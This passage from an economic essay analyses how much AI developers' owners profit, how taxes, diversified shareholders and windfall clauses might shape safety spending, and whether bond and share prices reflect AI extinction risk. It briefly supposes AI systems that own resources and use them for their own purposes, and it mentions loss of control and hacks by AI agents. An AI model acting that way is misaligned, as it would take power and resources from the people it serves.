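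In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of new technology as profit between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the two numbers behind this estimate. Innovators start with about 7% of the benefits, and their profits then shrink by 20% a year as others catch up. After five years, they keep 2.3% of that year's benefits.

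If AI were an average innovation with benefits of $10tn a year, its owners would keep $220bn and everyone else would get $9.78tn. The next table shows how much this split depends on the owners' starting share and how fast it shrinks. It assumes steady benefits and discounts later years at about 9%, the rate at which Nordhaus's two numbers give 2.2%.

| Starting share of the benefits | Loss each year | Share kept overall | Owners' part of $10tn a year |
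|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50% | 1.1% | $110bn |
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% | $220bn |
| 30% | 20% | 9.5% | $950bn |
| 30% | 5% | 19% | $1.9tn |

Profits from AI models seem to fade quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old, and it faces cheaper rivals, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that falls behind may therefore have to cut its high prices within months.

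But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of inventions, many of which competitors could easily copy. Microsoft and Google kept large profits from their products for decades. A leading AI company might release a better model whenever the profits from the last one fade, and so stay in the top part of the market. The 2.2% is a useful guide to how little innovators usually keep, but a poor forecast for one company.

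Investors have ignored that warning before. The value of internet and other "new economy" companies rose by about $6tn between 1995 and 2000. According to NBER, the rise would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created. Nordhaus blames the bubble on what he calls the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to make gold may expect to sell it at the old price, but the price falls once everyone can make it.

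In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best available model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6m, excluding earlier research and the purchase of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17% as shareholders feared that developers would need fewer expensive chips. The fall wiped out nearly $600bn of market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. For people who used AI, DeepSeek's release was mostly good news, since a capable model had become cheaper.

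The fear didn't last, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4tn, more than any company before it. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use much more of it. Some sellers may also have worried about new export controls or about China's progress in general. Still, a loss of that size is hard to explain unless investors thought AI might work well and earn its suppliers less.

Lower profits for developers don't always make the public safer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. Fierce competition also leaves owners with less to protect. The owners of the $1tn company barely broke even on their $10bn safety measure. If competition reduced the company's value to $100bn, the same measure would save them only $1bn. They would have no financial reason to buy it, and their customers would get cheap AI but face a higher risk.

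### Taxes and state ownership

Governments can also reduce what investors keep. They will have more reason to do so if AI replaces workers, because most governments depend on taxes on wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows in a simple model that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Governments would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. If AI systems eventually own most resources and use them for their own purposes, consumption taxes would also raise too little, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In the paper's simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% of the capital each year.

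The normal return on an investment is just enough to make someone invest, and economic rent is any return above that. If an investor would build a data centre for a return of 10% and it earns 30%, the other 20 percentage points are rent. The state can take most of the rent without stopping the project. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies still drill there.

In AI, rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk. Suppose a venture fund puts $1bn into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth $14bn, so the fund makes $4bn overall. A tax that takes half of the winner's gain and ignores the losses would cost $6.5bn and turn the fund's profit into a loss. If the fund can deduct its losses, it pays $2bn. A rent tax therefore has to treat gains and losses alike, which Korinek and Lockwood say is difficult in practice.

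If the state takes half of an AI company's profits, the owners have only half as much to lose from a disaster. But if they can deduct their safety spending in full, that spending also costs them half as much. The $10bn measure would cost them $5bn and save them $5bn, so the tax wouldn't change their decision. Without the deduction, the tax would make them less careful.

An investor who expects a government to nationalise an AI company in ten years has little reason to pay for safety measures that protect its profits after that. The US constitution requires fair compensation, but the owners would lose any profits that a court didn't count when setting the amount. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. A government seems more likely to take over an AI company outright as the company's systems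 become more useful in war.

Nationalising AI companies might not make citizens better off. A government that owned the most profitable AI would need their taxes even less than one that only taxed it, so nationalisation could create the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A sovereign wealth fund that bought AI shares early might be safer, particularly if it paid every citizen a dividend that ministers couldn't easily withhold. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds, and wider private ownership of AI companies, to prepare for an unpredictable future. A fund that buys at today's prices could still lose money if AI companies disappoint.

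### How owners can try to keep more

Investors can see these threats to their profits and try to avoid them. For the invented company described at the start, an extra five-percentage-point chance that rivals compete its profits away costs shareholders $45bn. They should therefore pay up to that much to prevent this by keeping rivals out, nearly as much as they would pay to remove a five-point risk of losing control of the AI. The safety spending would benefit everyone, while keeping rivals out would mostly take money from customers.

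One such strategy is exclusivity, where a developer keeps its best model for its own products or sells it only to a few favoured partners. Several leading developers also forbid customers to use their models' output to build a competing AI. These limits can serve a safety purpose, since a model that finds security flaws may be dangerous in the wrong hands. But they can also raise prices, and an outsider may have trouble telling which was the developer's main reason.

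Lock-in works more slowly. An AI agent that has spent two years learning how a law firm drafts its contracts is hard to replace, even if a rival's agent is better and costs half as much. In Nordhaus's terms, lock-in slows the yearly loss of profits. It also weakens one of a developer's reasons to be careful, because customers can't leave if the product becomes less reliable.

Lobbying can protect profits from both rivals and the state. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a new political group with more than $100m that supports candidates who want light regulation of AI. A developer might also lobby for strict rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. A ban on open-weight models, for example, could prevent misuse and also remove the developer's cheapest competition. The developer's financial motive is a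 good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the rule, though its safety argument may still be right.

High profits can also help safety. A company with a secure market can afford to hold back a dangerous model, and it has more to lose from a disaster. But its wealth may also let it influence the officials who are supposed to inspect the model.

### Saving for a world without wages

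It is uncertain what these profits would buy. For years, OpenAI advised investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that it was hard to know what role money would have after advanced AI. That arm also capped what early investors could earn.

This warning can be interpreted in two ways. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, a large fortune may add little to a comfortable life, and a bigger share of the profits isn't worth a bigger risk of disaster. But if wages disappear and goods still cost money, people without capital will depend on those who have it. Shares in AI companies would then be a hedge against lost wages, and people might buy them even if they disapproved of the whole project.

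*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how the second possibility might change saving today. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human workers on an uncertain date and raises productivity growth to 30% a year. The AI workers then go to households according to their wealth. In the main version, a household with 10% more wealth than average gets 10% more of them. Every household therefore saves to get a larger share, but because the households are all alike and save the same amount, they give up consumption and end up with the same share as before, much like the funds that all financed faster AI companies.

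In Maresca's model, the race for wealth raises the one-year interest rate from about 3% to 9.85% if households believe Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and to 16.34% if they believe those of the forecasting site Metaculus. Households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. The model leaves out differences in wealth and belief, limits on borrowing and any chance of catastrophe. It also fixes the arrival dates in advance, so it can't be used to test whether the extra savings would bring AI sooner.

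Some of those savings would presumably go to AI companies, which could buy more chips and hire more researchers. People who invest because they fear for their jobs might then help to pay for the systems that replace them. High interest rates, however, would slow data-centre construction, because builders rely heavily on loans. The size of either effect is unknown, but people who fear being left without capital have a motive to invest even if they expect AI to make society worse.

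### Promising the windfall in advance

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary remedy in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. For example, it might promise 20% of any profits above a threshold of 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.2tn a year. A company that made $2tn would then give away $160bn. The promise costs little today because profits on that scale are so unlikely. If investors see a 1% chance of a $2tn profit in a given year, the expected cost for that year is $1.6bn.

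The low cost of a windfall clause makes it easier to sign, and a company that signs might gain goodwill from governments and staff. Korinek and Lockwood see these clauses as another way to prepare, since they share exceptional gains without taxing normal returns. The clauses might also make the race less bitter, because losing would be a little less terrible for developers and their countries if every leading developer signed and the money went to the public everywhere.

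But signing is voluntary, and the owners who most want to keep the money are the least likely to sign. Investors might also prefer a rival that hasn't signed, particularly once a windfall looks likely and the promise becomes expensive.

Enforcement may be the larger problem. A company that earned more than 1% of world output would be richer than most governments and would have the best AI to help its lawyers. It could move profits to a business that the clause doesn't cover, spend so much on new data centres that it reports hardly any profit, or ask to renegotiate. Competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and a promise that cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be much more tempting to break.

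A company that did pay would still have a lot of power over the people it supported, especially if it chose who received the money. An independent fund with fixed rules would reduce this problem, although recipients without wages would still have little leverage if the payments stopped.

The clause could also fail to take effect during a large disruption. If AI replaced millions of workers and brought benefits of $10tn a year, but its owners kept only Nordhaus's 2.2%, their combined profits from it would be $220bn a year. That is less than a fifth of the $1.2tn threshold, so the workers would get nothing from the clause even if every company had signed it.

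## The view that owners of the whole market should want caution

In an AI disaster, a pension fund would lose money on its other shares as well as its AI shares. On this view, diversified owners should therefore want much more caution than founders do, even if they care only about money, and they hold enough shares to ask for it.

### A fund that owns 1% of everything

Suppose a fund owns 1% of the $1tn company in the earlier example and 1% of all other shares, which are worth $60tn. The catastrophe would cost people outside the company $20tn, including $12tn from a 20% fall in those other shares. The fund would lose its $10bn stake in the AI company and $120bn on its other shares.

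The $10bn safety measure cuts the chance of this from 2% to 1%, so it is worth 1% of $130bn, or $1.3bn, to the fund. The fund's part of the cost is only $0.1bn. A founder with shares only in the AI company would still just break even.

If each further $10bn measure halves the remaining risk, the fund would want four measures, society would want five, and owners with no other shares would want at most one. The fund would want fewer than society because the other $8tn of harm falls on things it doesn't own, such as people's homes, health and wages.

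Like the part-owners of several AI companies, a diversified owner has less to gain from a race. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, points out that a better-run Burger King mostly takes customers from McDonald's, so an index fund that owns both gains little. No index fund owns every AI developer, though, since OpenAI is still private and index funds can't invest in many Chinese developers.

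But the same arithmetic can favour speed. If AI makes other companies more productive, a delay costs the fund money across its whole portfolio. Suppose the safety measure held back a useful model, and this lowered the value of all other shares by 0.2%. The fund would lose another $1.2bn and only break even. It therefore has a much stronger reason to favour precautions that cost one company money than to favour precautions that slow AI down for everybody.

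### Risks that a fund cannot spread

Diversification protects investors from one company's bad luck, but not from systematic risk, the risk of a shock that hits nearly all companies. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, therefore argues that index funds should use their votes to reduce systematic risk, even where this lowers profits at a particular company. For example, a fund might help a large bank's managers resist an activist investor who wants them to take bigger risks, because the crisis of 2007–09 showed that one bank's failure can hurt shares across the market.

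Gordon wrote about climate change, financial crises and, more tentatively, social unrest. An AI company that could cause a disaster on its own looks more like a bank than an oil company, since no single oil company can cause a climate shock. Madison Condon, another law professor, calculated that investors in the whole market would gain if ExxonMobil cut its production drastically, even if ExxonMobil's shares fell sharply. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock objected that other producers, including state-owned ones, might pump the oil instead. Their objection applies to AI when a precaution makes a careful developer lose its lead, because a less careful one may then build the dangerous system.

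Gordon doesn't expect index funds to lead campaigns. Their fees are tiny, so he recommends "rational reticence", which means supporting rules that make companies disclose risks and otherwise waiting for other shareholders to propose measures worth voting for. He also rejects the broader idea that such "universal owners" could look after society as a whole. Savers have interests apart from their portfolios, poorer people own few shares, much of the economy is privately held, and governments won't hand their power to fund managers.

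### What savers want besides money

Gordon's argument works even if investors are entirely selfish. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, instead assume that shareholders care somewhat about other people. The economist Milton Friedman had argued in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as they can within the rules and leave charity to the shareholders. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because shareholders can donate their own dividends, but disagree when a company's profit is inseparable from the harm it does. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings can give her dividends to gun control groups, but that may do less good than if Walmart stopped selling high-capacity magazines. The case is even clearer for an AI catastrophe, because shareholders could not undo it by donating their dividends.

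In their model, a shareholder votes for the less harmful option if the lost profit is smaller than the harm it prevents multiplied by the weight she gives to other people's losses. That weight is 0% if she is purely selfish and 100% if she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own. In the AI example, the second safety measure costs the company $10bn but saves its owners $5bn and other people $100bn. The owners lose $5bn overall, so a shareholder should vote for the measure if her weight is above 5%.

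| Measure, at $10bn each | Value to the diversified fund, which pays $0.1bn | Weight on others at which a shareholder with only AI shares votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.3bn | Anything above 0% |
| Second | $0.65bn | 5% |
| Third | $0.33bn | 15% |
| Fourth | $0.16bn | 35% |
| Fifth | $0.08bn | 75% |

A modest amount of conscience therefore does about as much as diversification in this example. But a stock market can weaken the effect of conscience. Suppose a company is worth $100bn if it acts responsibly and $150bn if it doesn't. A bidder who cares only about money can offer $120bn and threaten to pay less to anyone who refuses. Each small shareholder knows her decision won't change the result, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the bid. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They note that US law now makes such bids much harder, and few people could afford to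 buy a $2tn company anyway. They think some drift may remain because boards and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

### Selling shares or voting them

A worried shareholder can sell her shares or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company can pay a fixed sum to stop polluting. When responsible investors sell, the share price falls, and some managers may clean up to restore it. But selfish investors then buy the cheap shares, which undoes much of the effect. Hedge funds have done this with oil shares. The model has an outcome in which nobody sells and no company changes, unless the most committed investors would each pay most of the clean-up cost for the sake of others.

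Voting works better because it costs a small shareholder little. Someone with $1,000 in the $1tn AI company would lose $5 if it adopted the second safety measure, while society would gain $95bn. If she votes as though her vote will decide the matter, even a slight concern for others is enough to make her support it. Broccardo and colleagues find that when most shareholders have such a concern, their votes produce the best outcome for society. When most are selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is the better strategy, though an imperfect one.

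In the model, everyone knows how large the harm is and votes bind the company. But experts disagree widely about the danger of AI, and most US shareholder proposals are only advisory. The model also leaves out an advantage of selling, which is that a divestment campaign makes the news whenever a famous investor joins it, while a vote makes the news twice at most.

An index fund can't drop a company, but its customers can move to a fund that votes differently. Broccardo and colleagues expect this to be more effective than selling the company's shares. A fund shrinks when customers leave it, while selling a share only transfers it to another owner. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, has also begun to let some clients choose how to vote.

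### Better information for investors

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, rely less on votes and more on what it costs a company to look risky. They describe four channels: insurance, independent audits, the standards that large buyers set for suppliers, and the checks investors make before they invest. The value of an AI project to an investor, in their account, is

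*E* − *λσ*

where *E* is the expected return, *σ* measures how far the return might stray from it, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose *E* is $100m, *σ* is $60m and *λ* is ½. The project is then worth $70m. If an audit persuades the investor that *σ* is only $40m, the value rises to $80m, and the company has a reason to pay for the audit. All four channels need reliable information, so Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to disclose their risks in a standard form.

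This formula suits a venture fund with a few large stakes better than a pension fund. Much of one company's *σ* disappears in a portfolio of thousands of companies, and the harm to other companies isn't in *E* unless someone adds it, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. Khomyn, the finance lecturer who wrote CNA's commentary on the listing, objects that disclosure works only when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it. Khomyn thinks they can do neither with catastrophic AI. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages on risks and 64 on the business, and buyers still bid up its shares on the first day.

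Investors can also push against caution once a disaster fades from memory. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill and to shift money towards renewable energy. In February 2025, with its shares lagging and an activist hedge fund among its owners, BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5bn a year. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

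### How shareholders have voted

In 2024, more than 36% of votes at Apple backed a shareholder request for a report on the company's use of AI, according to Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Apple Shareholders Stunted*. Supporters included Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General. An AI proposal was again the most popular shareholder proposal in 2025, but no AI proposal reached Apple's ballot in 2026.

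Other companies did hold votes on AI proposals that year. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counts eight at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The one at IBM won only 2.4% of the vote. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta lost by wide margins, including one on its use of data for AI (Barchart, *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*, 2026). At the Canadian software company Shopify, the board called a proposal on responsible AI a "solution in search of a problem", and 86.14% of votes went against it (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

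Founders with extra votes explain part of this. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31%, would have won 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. Yet the Shopify proposal's own backers put its support among independent shareholders at only 26.7%, and IBM has no controlling founder, so most ordinary investors didn't want these proposals.

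They may have had good reasons. A report on training data does little to prevent a loss of control, so a fund manager could vote against it and still fear a catastrophe. The votes at Meta, Alphabet, IBM and Shopify also came before the summer's hacks by AI agents became public. No large index manager seems to have publicly demanded more caution in response, and most of the big AI companies won't hold another annual meeting until 2027.

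By then shareholders may find it harder to ask. Companies used to seek the opinion of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before they left a shareholder proposal off the ballot. The staff largely stopped giving these opinions for the 2026 season. Submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), and about 7% of the proposals that reached a vote passed. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that none of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote. A year earlier, four of the twelve Amazon challenged did.

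Average support for the remaining proposals rose to 27.9% (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*), perhaps because the weakest ones were gone. In December, McRitchie (2026, *Lobby Day*) urged Congress to oppose the SEC's rescission of Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put eligible shareholder proposals on the ballot.

Norway's fund is probably the closest real match for the invented one, since it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Since 2023 it has asked boards to understand and oversee the risks of AI, which is a request for better management rather than slower development. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusion rules, partly because they might have forced it to sell shares in the largest US technology companies. The dispute was about Israel, not AI safety, but it showed how reluctant a diversified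 owner can be to sell those shares. Vanguard, one of the biggest index managers, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies in 2024.

### Why index funds hold back

Fund managers pay for a campaign and receive very little of the benefit. The fund in the example holds $610bn of shares. If its manager charges 0.05% of the fund's value a year, the safety measure's net benefit of $1.2bn would raise the manager's income by $600,000 a year, enough to pay a few analysts. Rival managers with the same shares would gain just as much without doing anything.

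A larger problem is that index funds would lose so much if AI slowed down. Khomyn estimates that about 44% of an S&P 500 fund depends on how well AI does. Six technology companies produced 57% of the index's gains between April and October 2026, and without them the index would have risen by about 4% instead of 10%.

Suppose an industry-wide pause cut the value of the AI-dependent part by a tenth. A saver with $100 in the fund would lose $4.40. Even if a catastrophe would make the whole fund worthless, the pause would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 4.4 percentage points. A saver who shares Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk might accept that trade, but one who puts the risk at 2% would reject it even if the pause removed the danger completely. Financial self-interest can therefore lead a diversified owner to support a $10bn safety measure at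 one company and to oppose a general slowdown.

The law adds to this reluctance. Managers of private US pensions must act only for the benefit of the plan's members, and regulators have disagreed about how far managers may consider anything except returns. Gordon thinks that even a strict reading of this duty allows managers to try to reduce systematic risk, because lower risk is itself a financial benefit. That benefit should be easier to show for climate change or banking, where economists have long records of losses, than for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

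Fund managers also have to consider competition law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. If the same three managers jointly asked AI companies to slow down, they could expect a similar lawsuit. Gordon responds to this kind of worry by arguing that each manager would decide separately, and that consumers also benefit when the economy avoids a disaster. That defence is easier to make for safety tests than for a pause, because a pause would reduce the supply of new AI products, much as the managers allegedly reduced the supply of coal.

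### Buying AI shares to pay for safety

Other investors who fear AI buy the shares to fund work on AI safety. That is roughly the policy of Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He argues that Anthropic would have found other backers, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money, and that he can give more when he is richer. His shares should also be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations are most needed. A grant programme he funds gave $16m in 2022 and $41m in 2024, and accounts for about half of his giving.

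Work by Broccardo and colleagues lends his first argument some support. If selling a share does little because someone else buys it, refusing to buy one probably does little either. But this is truer of a listed company than of a start-up with few backers, and critics think Anthropic might have had a harder start without investors who shared its concerns. Tallinn doubts this, but he finds it plausible that the investors' names helped Anthropic recruit staff.

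Critics also say that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it harder to criticise the company later. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for that reason and partly because he didn't want a financial stake to bias his judgement. Tallinn concedes that his policy looks worse when judged by what would happen if everyone in his position followed it. The 100 funds that financed faster AI had the same problem, since each could say that its money made little difference. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but leave the question open.

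Tallinn's plan also depends on being able to sell his shares in time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he admits that the plan works poorly if very powerful AI arrives soon. Anthropic's listing should make it easier for early backers to sell, but safety researchers would still need time to use the money.

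## Do markets price loss of control or extinction?

An investor who sells shares in a company because it might wipe out humanity has to put the money somewhere else, and extinction would make her new investment worthless too. Switching to another company can protect her from most dangers, but not from extinction. Share prices therefore contain less information about extinction risk than people tend to assume.

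### What extinction does to a price

To price an asset, economists go through the futures that might happen. For each one, they multiply the asset's payoff by the probability of that future and by how much an extra dollar would matter to investors there. The price is the total:

price = sum of (probability × weight of money × payoff).

Investors value an extra dollar more in a depression, when people are short of money, than in a boom. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reasonably assumes that investors place no value on payments that would arrive after human extinction.

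In a simple example, the next decade has an 80% chance of ordinary growth and a 20% chance of an AI boom. Investors value a dollar half as much in the boom as under ordinary growth, because everyone is richer. A power company's share pays $100 in both futures. An AI company's share pays $50 under ordinary growth and $400 in the boom. Ignoring interest, the power share is worth $80 + $10 = $90 and the AI share is worth $40 + $40 = $80.

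Investors then learn of a 10% chance of extinction, which makes both of the other futures a tenth less likely. The power share falls to $81 and the AI share to $72. Both have lost 10%, so the AI share still costs eight-ninths as much as the power share. The prices would be the same if the AI company were the only source of the danger.

Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, when two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if they survive. Two AI developers with the same prospects in every future where people survive should therefore have the same share price, even if one of them creates nearly all the extinction risk. The careful developer can't raise money more cheaply than the other.

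AI shares could still fall further than other shares if the chance of extinction mostly replaced the chance of a boom, since an AI system strong enough to cause the boom might also be strong enough to kill everyone. If all ten percentage points came from the boom, the power share would fall to $85 and the AI share to $60. But a careful AI company's shares would fall as much as a reckless one's, because both companies would have lost half their chance of a boom.

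### Fast and Safe

Two hypothetical companies, Fast and Safe, show how this affects investors' choices. If the world builds Fast's AI, people have an 80% chance of survival, and Fast's investors triple their money if they live. If the world builds Safe's AI instead, the chance of survival is 98%, and Safe's investors double their money if they live.

A small investor can't affect which AI the world builds. If other investors have already chosen Safe, she faces a 2% risk whatever she buys. Each dollar in Fast is then worth $2.94 on average, compared with $1.96 in Safe, assuming Fast still makes money from a smaller business. If the others have chosen Fast, the figures are $2.40 and $1.60, so she buys Fast either way.

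An investor large enough to decide which AI gets built faces a different choice, because her investment changes the risk. If she cares only about money, she still picks Fast, which has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times her stake, compared with 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 times for Safe.

She may change her mind if she also values being alive. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Write *v* for how much better it is to be alive with her original stake than to be dead. Then

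Fast is worth 0.8 × (*v* + ln 3), and Safe is worth 0.98 × (*v* + ln 2).

The two are equal when *v* is about 1.1, and she picks Safe when *v* is higher. Tripling her wealth also adds about 1.1 units, so she should choose Safe if staying alive matters more to her than tripling her money, as it surely would to most people.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones put *v* much higher, at about 6, based on what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the decisive investor would accept Fast only if it offered at least a 92% chance of survival.

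Even so, Jones found that people with logarithmic utility might accept an enormous risk for enough growth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of growth adds 0.1 units of satisfaction, while the risk removes, on average, 1% of the value of life, which is 0.06 units at first, so it is worth continuing. The value of life rises as people get richer and reaches 10 units after 40 years. The yearly loss then equals the gain, so they should stop. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the chance that extinction has already happened is about a third.

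This result depends heavily on how much people enjoy extra wealth once they are already rich. If their satisfaction levels off faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. At that level of risk aversion, even infinite wealth adds only one unit of satisfaction to the six they started with.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much of this risk a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if some of the risk were unavoidable. The planner would accept that unavoidable risk only if people's satisfaction could grow without limit, and even then would pay a lot for safety.

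The limit can change the decisive investor's choice. With logarithmic utility, which has no limit, and a *v* of 6, she switches back to Fast if it multiplies her money by about nine. With the higher risk aversion, Fast is worth at most 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 units however much it pays, while Safe is worth 6.4, so she stays with Safe.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger, which is useful because experts disagree about how large the danger is. It does depend on safety spending being effective, since a planner willing to pay a great deal to remove a risk may still find nothing that works. The argument also concerns a planner who chooses the level of risk for everyone, whereas most shareholders are in the small investor's position. They can accept the argument and still make more money from Fast.

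### Looking for fear in interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a blog post, and then in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that fear of extinction should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People see less reason to save if they expect to become rich or to die, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. Higher rates lower today's price of anything that pays in the distant future.

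The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. The remaining term, ρ, stands for impatience and includes the yearly chance of extinction. With an impatience of 1% and a σ of 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. If transformative AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, far above anything investors have seen in a stable rich country.

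Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the rule with professional forecasts covering up to 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample of ordinary bonds, the difference was about 0.2 points. Growth forecasts explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates.

Nobody can run such a test for extinction. The closest evidence comes from people who learned they would live longer or die sooner than they had thought. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, although someone who expects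 to die early may still save for children who will outlive her.

In their blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly mistaken. But the 31% rate applies only if people are certain that explosive growth is about to start. A less certain prospect raises rates much less. Under the pricing rule, a 10% chance of extinction before a bond pays out lowers the bond's price by 10%, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly yield of a 30-year bond.

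| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Fall in the price of a 30-year bond | Rise in its yearly yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 25% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 50% | 2.3 points |

The table applies equally to a future in which AI makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two possibilities "doom" and "bliss" and show that nobody can use asset prices to tell them apart. A high interest rate might therefore reflect strong expectations of either one.

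During 2025 the US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. If impatience and ordinary growth account for 2 points, the remaining half a point would be consistent with about a 14% chance of doom or bliss over thirty years. It would also be consistent with no chance, because government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can easily move rates by half a point. So these yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that doom or bliss is more likely than not by the 2050s, but they are compatible with the lower end of Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

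The change in real rates over time is no more alarming. The real rate on ten-year US bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, and averaged about 2% in 2025. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would have added about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction within ten years. Hardly anyone would attribute all of the rise to AI. In an interview recorded in March for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, one of the three economists, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

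Investors could also be wrong without anyone correcting them. Usually a trader who spots a mistake can profit from it, and her trades help correct the price. A trader who expects extinction can bet against 30-year bonds, which lose about a quarter of their value if real yields rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. But her bet loses money unless other investors also become worried, and they must do so while she still has time to spend her winnings.

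Fear of extinction gives people a reason to save less, because a saver gives up money now whether or not she survives to spend the savings. If she gives up a dollar today for $1.50 in ten years and has a 60% chance of being alive to spend it, she can expect only 90 cents. Some people doubt that this fear would change saving at all, since savings matter only in the futures in which she survives, but that overlooks the dollar she also gives up in the futures in which she dies.

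Expected growth is harder to infer from interest rates than expected extinction is. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, an extra dollar may matter as much after the boom as before it, and rates needn't rise. These exceptions don't apply to the prospect of extinction, which would raise rates in every model that Chow and colleagues reviewed.

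### Bond yields when new models come out

Interest rates depend on too many things to isolate the effect of AI from their level, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields change when investors get news about AI. Their first study compared US government bond yields before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields mostly fell, by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The moves were of ordinary size, whereas Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves in no particular direction.

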